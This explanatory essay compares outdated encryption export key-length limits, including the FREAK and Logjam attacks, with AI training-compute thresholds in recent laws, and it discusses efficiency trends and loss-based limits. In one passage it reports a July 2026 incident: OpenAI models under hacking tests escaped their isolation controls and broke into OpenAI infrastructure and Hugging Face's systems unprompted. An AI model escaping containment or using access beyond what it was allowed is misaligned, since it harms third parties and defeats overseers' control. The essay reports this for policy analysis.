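The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000) introduced the 64-bit threshold in the same package that allowed most exports with keys of any length, so the threshold never served as a general limit in the United States. It only separated mass-market products that were released from the controls from those that still needed a review. In 2002 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the successor to the Bureau of Export Administration, extended mass-market treatment to products with longer keys.

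Over the same years, the government also kept revising its limit on the speed of exported computers, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The rules announced in October 1995 required a licence to export computers faster than 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China and Russia. Later announcements raised this threshold.

| Announced | Licence threshold for civilian buyers |
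|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |

The threshold did not change for almost four years, then rose about 27-fold in two and a half. Ordinary processors were catching up with it, and buyers could link several cheap machines to match the speed of an expensive one. Commerce Under Secretary William Reinsch said in late 1998, "The secret here is the chips, not the box," according to EE Times' *Vienna agreement loosens some exports*. Commerce officials already expected the computer controls to end eventually. In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with a different measure of performance.

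Raising the limit on computer speed at least kept the controls on unusually powerful computers and off ordinary ones for a while. No limit on key length could suit both users and the police, because a key long enough to protect a bank's customers from thieves was also long enough to frustrate a wiretap. Every increase that helped users therefore made the limit less useful to the police.

### Export-grade encryption after 2000

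Many web servers and browsers kept their export-grade modes long after US firms had stopped needing them, mostly to stay compatible with old software. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could exploit these modes even when both sides of a connection supported strong encryption.

The weak point was the start of the connection, where the browser and the server use public-key encryption to agree on a secret key for the rest of the session. In the export-grade modes, the public keys had 512 bits. Unlike the secret keys in the contests, these could be broken without trying every possible key. An attacker can break RSA, a common type, by factoring a large number into two primes. Researchers had factored such a 512-bit number in August 1999, five months before the Commerce Department decontrolled 512-bit key-management products.

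In the FREAK attack, disclosed in March 2015, an attacker who could intercept a connection altered the browser's opening message to request export-grade RSA. Because of a programming error, many browsers, including Apple's Safari, accepted the weak key that came back, although they hadn't requested it. The attacker could factor that key in hours with about $100 of rented computing. At the time of disclosure, 26.3% of all servers offering secure web connections accepted export-grade RSA, as did 36.7% of those with certificates that browsers trusted.

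Logjam, which another team disclosed that May, worked against Diffie–Hellman key exchange, the main alternative to RSA. It exploited a flaw in the security protocol itself, so even a browser with no programming errors could be vulnerable. Among the million most popular web domains, 8.4% of those with secure connections were open to the attack. Of the vulnerable servers, 82% used the same 512-bit prime number. After a week of calculations for that prime, the researchers could break each connection in about a minute.

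## Are compute thresholds for AI going out of date in the same way?

Compute thresholds are going out of date, possibly faster than key lengths did, but in a different way. Faster computers and better programs both made a 56-bit key easier to break. With a compute threshold, cheaper computing is a reason to raise it, because more models cross it, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because capable models can stay below it.

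### What a threshold does

Training an AI model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, through a vast number of simple calculations. Compute thresholds are expressed as a number of these calculations, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication.

Developers can estimate the total before they start. A common rule of thumb for the main stage of training a language model is:

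training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of text

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below every threshold in the table.

| Law | Line | What follows above it |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023, since revoked | 10^26 FLOP | The developer had to report to the government |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk |
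| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | The model counts as a frontier model, with the strictest rules for developers that have at least $500 million in revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Much the same as in California, since amendments in March 2026 |

The first two rows are based on *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which defends compute thresholds, and the others are based on the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Illinois has also adopted California's definition. In the EU, a developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

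### Two ways a threshold ages

When the 2023 order introduced the 10^26 threshold, no model on the market had crossed it. Grok 3 became the first to do so, in February 2025. *Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that training compute grows about fourfold a year, which is tenfold in 20 months. The research group Epoch AI projects roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to the Center for Data Innovation. For the EU's lower threshold, Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028. A rule written for a handful of unusual models would then cover hundreds, many of them well behind the most advanced.

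Better algorithms have the opposite effect. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, so that reaching a given level of capability takes a third as much computation as it did a year earlier. After three years, a model that once needed 10^26 FLOP needs:

10^26 / 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

Measured in bits, as key strength is, the threshold loses log2(3), or about 1.6 bits, a year at the assumed rate. Under Moore's law a key lost two-thirds of a bit a year, so the threshold goes out of date more than twice as fast. This result depends heavily on the assumed rate.

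| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed after three years | Bits lost per year | Time until 10^25 FLOP does the work of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.0 | 3 years 4 months |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1.6 | 2 years 1 month |
| 10 times | 10^23 | 3.3 | 1 year |

Nobody outside the companies has a reliable figure for 2026, but progress has probably sped up. In November, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Loss also falls when a company uses more computation, so efficiency isn't necessarily growing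 seven times as fast.

Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on the law's purpose. A threshold meant to pick out the most advanced models of the day has to rise as training runs grow, while one meant to catch any model capable of a certain harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, has to fall as efficiency improves. California's law has both aims to some degree. Concern about catastrophic harm motivated it, but its review clause calls for a definition that covers models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development".

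### The frontier models below the line

Even a law aimed only at frontier models can now miss some of them if its threshold is 10^26 FLOP. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some considerably less. The models below that threshold included some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expected progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms.

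McCandlish's figure includes reinforcement learning, the main training stage after pretraining, so the omission of that stage is not part of the explanation. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes it is cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The rules themselves often leave out the computation used for later stages and for generating training data. Pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its law, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, but developers now put a lot of computation into these other uses.

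Distillation, the training of a smaller model on the output of a larger one, is harder to rule out. The smaller model's total may leave out the computation used for the larger one. Vladimir Nesov, replying to the post, thought that one of the Claude Opus models might have been partly distilled from Anthropic's larger Mythos 5. If so, part of the apparent gain in efficiency comes from computation that went into another model.

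Nesov also guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded 10^26 FLOP. If so, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under California's law, although most of the models it released in 2026 are not frontier models.

### Did the threshold exclude the Hugging Face incident?

McCandlish also blamed reliance on the 10^26 line for leaving a serious incident outside regulation. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had reduced some safeguards for the tests. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts that they then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced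 it to its own tests.

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the state said the break-in did not qualify. The office's explanation concerned the kind of incident: it told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The law's short list of reportable incidents includes death, physical injury and dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model outside an evaluation. The break-in injured nobody, and it began during an evaluation.

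So the law's definition of an incident is enough to explain why the break-in was not reportable. McCandlish could still be right that compute was also an obstacle, if the models involved took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, but AI companies usually keep training compute secret. Either way, lowering the threshold to 10^25 would not have made the break-in reportable unless the legislature had also widened the definition.

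California's own proposals fit this reading. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state in August to strengthen the law. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists wider incident reporting and baseline standards for all AI companies among the recommendations that the state published in November. Baseline standards would make it less important whether a model falls above or below a compute threshold.

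### Should the line move, or go?

Some critics object to any fixed threshold. The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker has argued that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to support one. The policy analyst Dean Ball would rather regulate the companies at the frontier than single out models by their training compute. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write and regularly update a definition based on dangerous capabilities.

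Defenders of thresholds, including the Institute for Law and AI, reply that a threshold is only a first filter. It identifies models that deserve a closer look, and evaluations can then establish what those models can do. *Training Compute Thresholds* argues that compute is a useful guide because it tracks a model's loss, capabilities and risks. Developers can also calculate compute, and so learn their duties, before training begins, whereas a capability test needs a trained model.

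The filter argument works well against the complaint that thresholds cover too many models, since regulators can exempt the harmless ones after a closer look. It is much weaker against McCandlish's evidence, because capable models below the threshold don't get that closer look. The European Commission can partly remedy this in the EU by designating a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if it is capable enough.

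Anthropic wants to keep the compute threshold but lower it. When it supported SB 53, the company called 10^26 FLOP a starting point, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its competitors do, so the lower threshold would newly cover more of Anthropic's models than of most other companies'. The change is modest by the arithmetic above. If efficiency has tripled every year since the 2023 order, a threshold as strict as 10^26 was then would now be about 3.7 × 10^24, well below Anthropic's proposal.

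David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would burden small firms and independent developers, who can't absorb compliance costs as easily as the big laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts that threshold about 100 times below the 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models. His objection is a good one against a threshold that applies to everybody, but it has less force against Anthropic's proposal, which concerns large developers, or a law like California's, which reserves its strictest rules for companies with $500 million in revenue. Four days after Sacks objected, McCandlish's statement made 10^27 look like a poor guide to what a leading model needs.

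### Provisions for changing the number

Lawmakers expected the thresholds to go out of date. The EU's law lets the Commission amend its threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, for reasons such as improvements in algorithms and hardware.

California's procedure is weaker because the state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes, which the legislature must then pass. Under California Business and Professions Code section 22757.14, the department must review the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" every year, starting by 1 January 2027. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, an earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust definitions by regulation, but legislators removed that power to satisfy opponents.

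The department must also consider whether developers can tell before training if they are covered, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The first two favour thresholds based on compute over those based on capability. The third gives compute thresholds little advantage as long as companies keep their figures secret.

### Would a limit on loss age better?

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that AI companies agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss. They would promise not to cross each limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. Loss is attractive because it falls whether a company uses more computation or better algorithms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a member of the evaluation group METR who considers loss a much better guide than compute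 for this reason.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss figures in response. He thinks loss is an excellent research tool but has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as writing code and solving science problems. A company could therefore keep making its models more capable without ever reaching the limit.

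Pachocki had acknowledged this problem and three others. Companies' figures are hard to compare, a given loss doesn't correspond to any particular danger, and nobody knows how low loss can go. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) adds that companies could game the metric. For example, a model that never uses the letter Z could be extremely capable but bad at predicting ordinary text that contains it. The paper would still accept a loss limit as one measure among several.

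### How far the comparison with key lengths holds

Applying the RSA contests to compute thresholds is an inference. People arguing about thresholds mostly reason from recent changes in how companies train models. In 2026 most writers who brought up the encryption rules were discussing the June export controls on access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 rather than compute thresholds. Those controls raise the question of whether a government can keep software from people abroad, and the spread of foreign encryption products in the 1990s is more relevant to that question than the contests are.

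The export limit capped the protection that foreign customers could easily buy from US firms, so they became exposed to thieves as it went out of date. A compute threshold lets a company train a model of any size, as long as it accepts the duties that come with it. If the threshold is too low, companies do unnecessary paperwork, and if it is too high, the authorities don't hear about models they should know about. Pachocki's loss limit would be closer to the export limit, because companies would agree to stay on one side of it.

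Measuring how outdated a compute threshold has become is also much harder. Cryptographers can calculate the cost of finding a key, and Deep Crack showed how far off the 1996 estimates were. No formula converts FLOPs into capability, because capability also depends on the data, the algorithms and the later stages of training. McCandlish concedes that Anthropic doesn't know its competitors' figures.

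The biggest difference is that encryption users could easily move to 128-bit keys and stop worrying about brute-force search, whereas any compute threshold will go out of date because it is used to sort models and the models keep changing. Changing a threshold by a factor of ten shifts it by only 3.3 bits, which makes up for about two years of progress if efficiency triples yearly.

The limit on the speed of exported computers is a closer precedent for compute thresholds, since it also separated ordinary machines from unusual ones and officials had to keep revising it. But they only ever needed to raise that limit, while legislators now have reasons both to raise and to lower the compute threshold.
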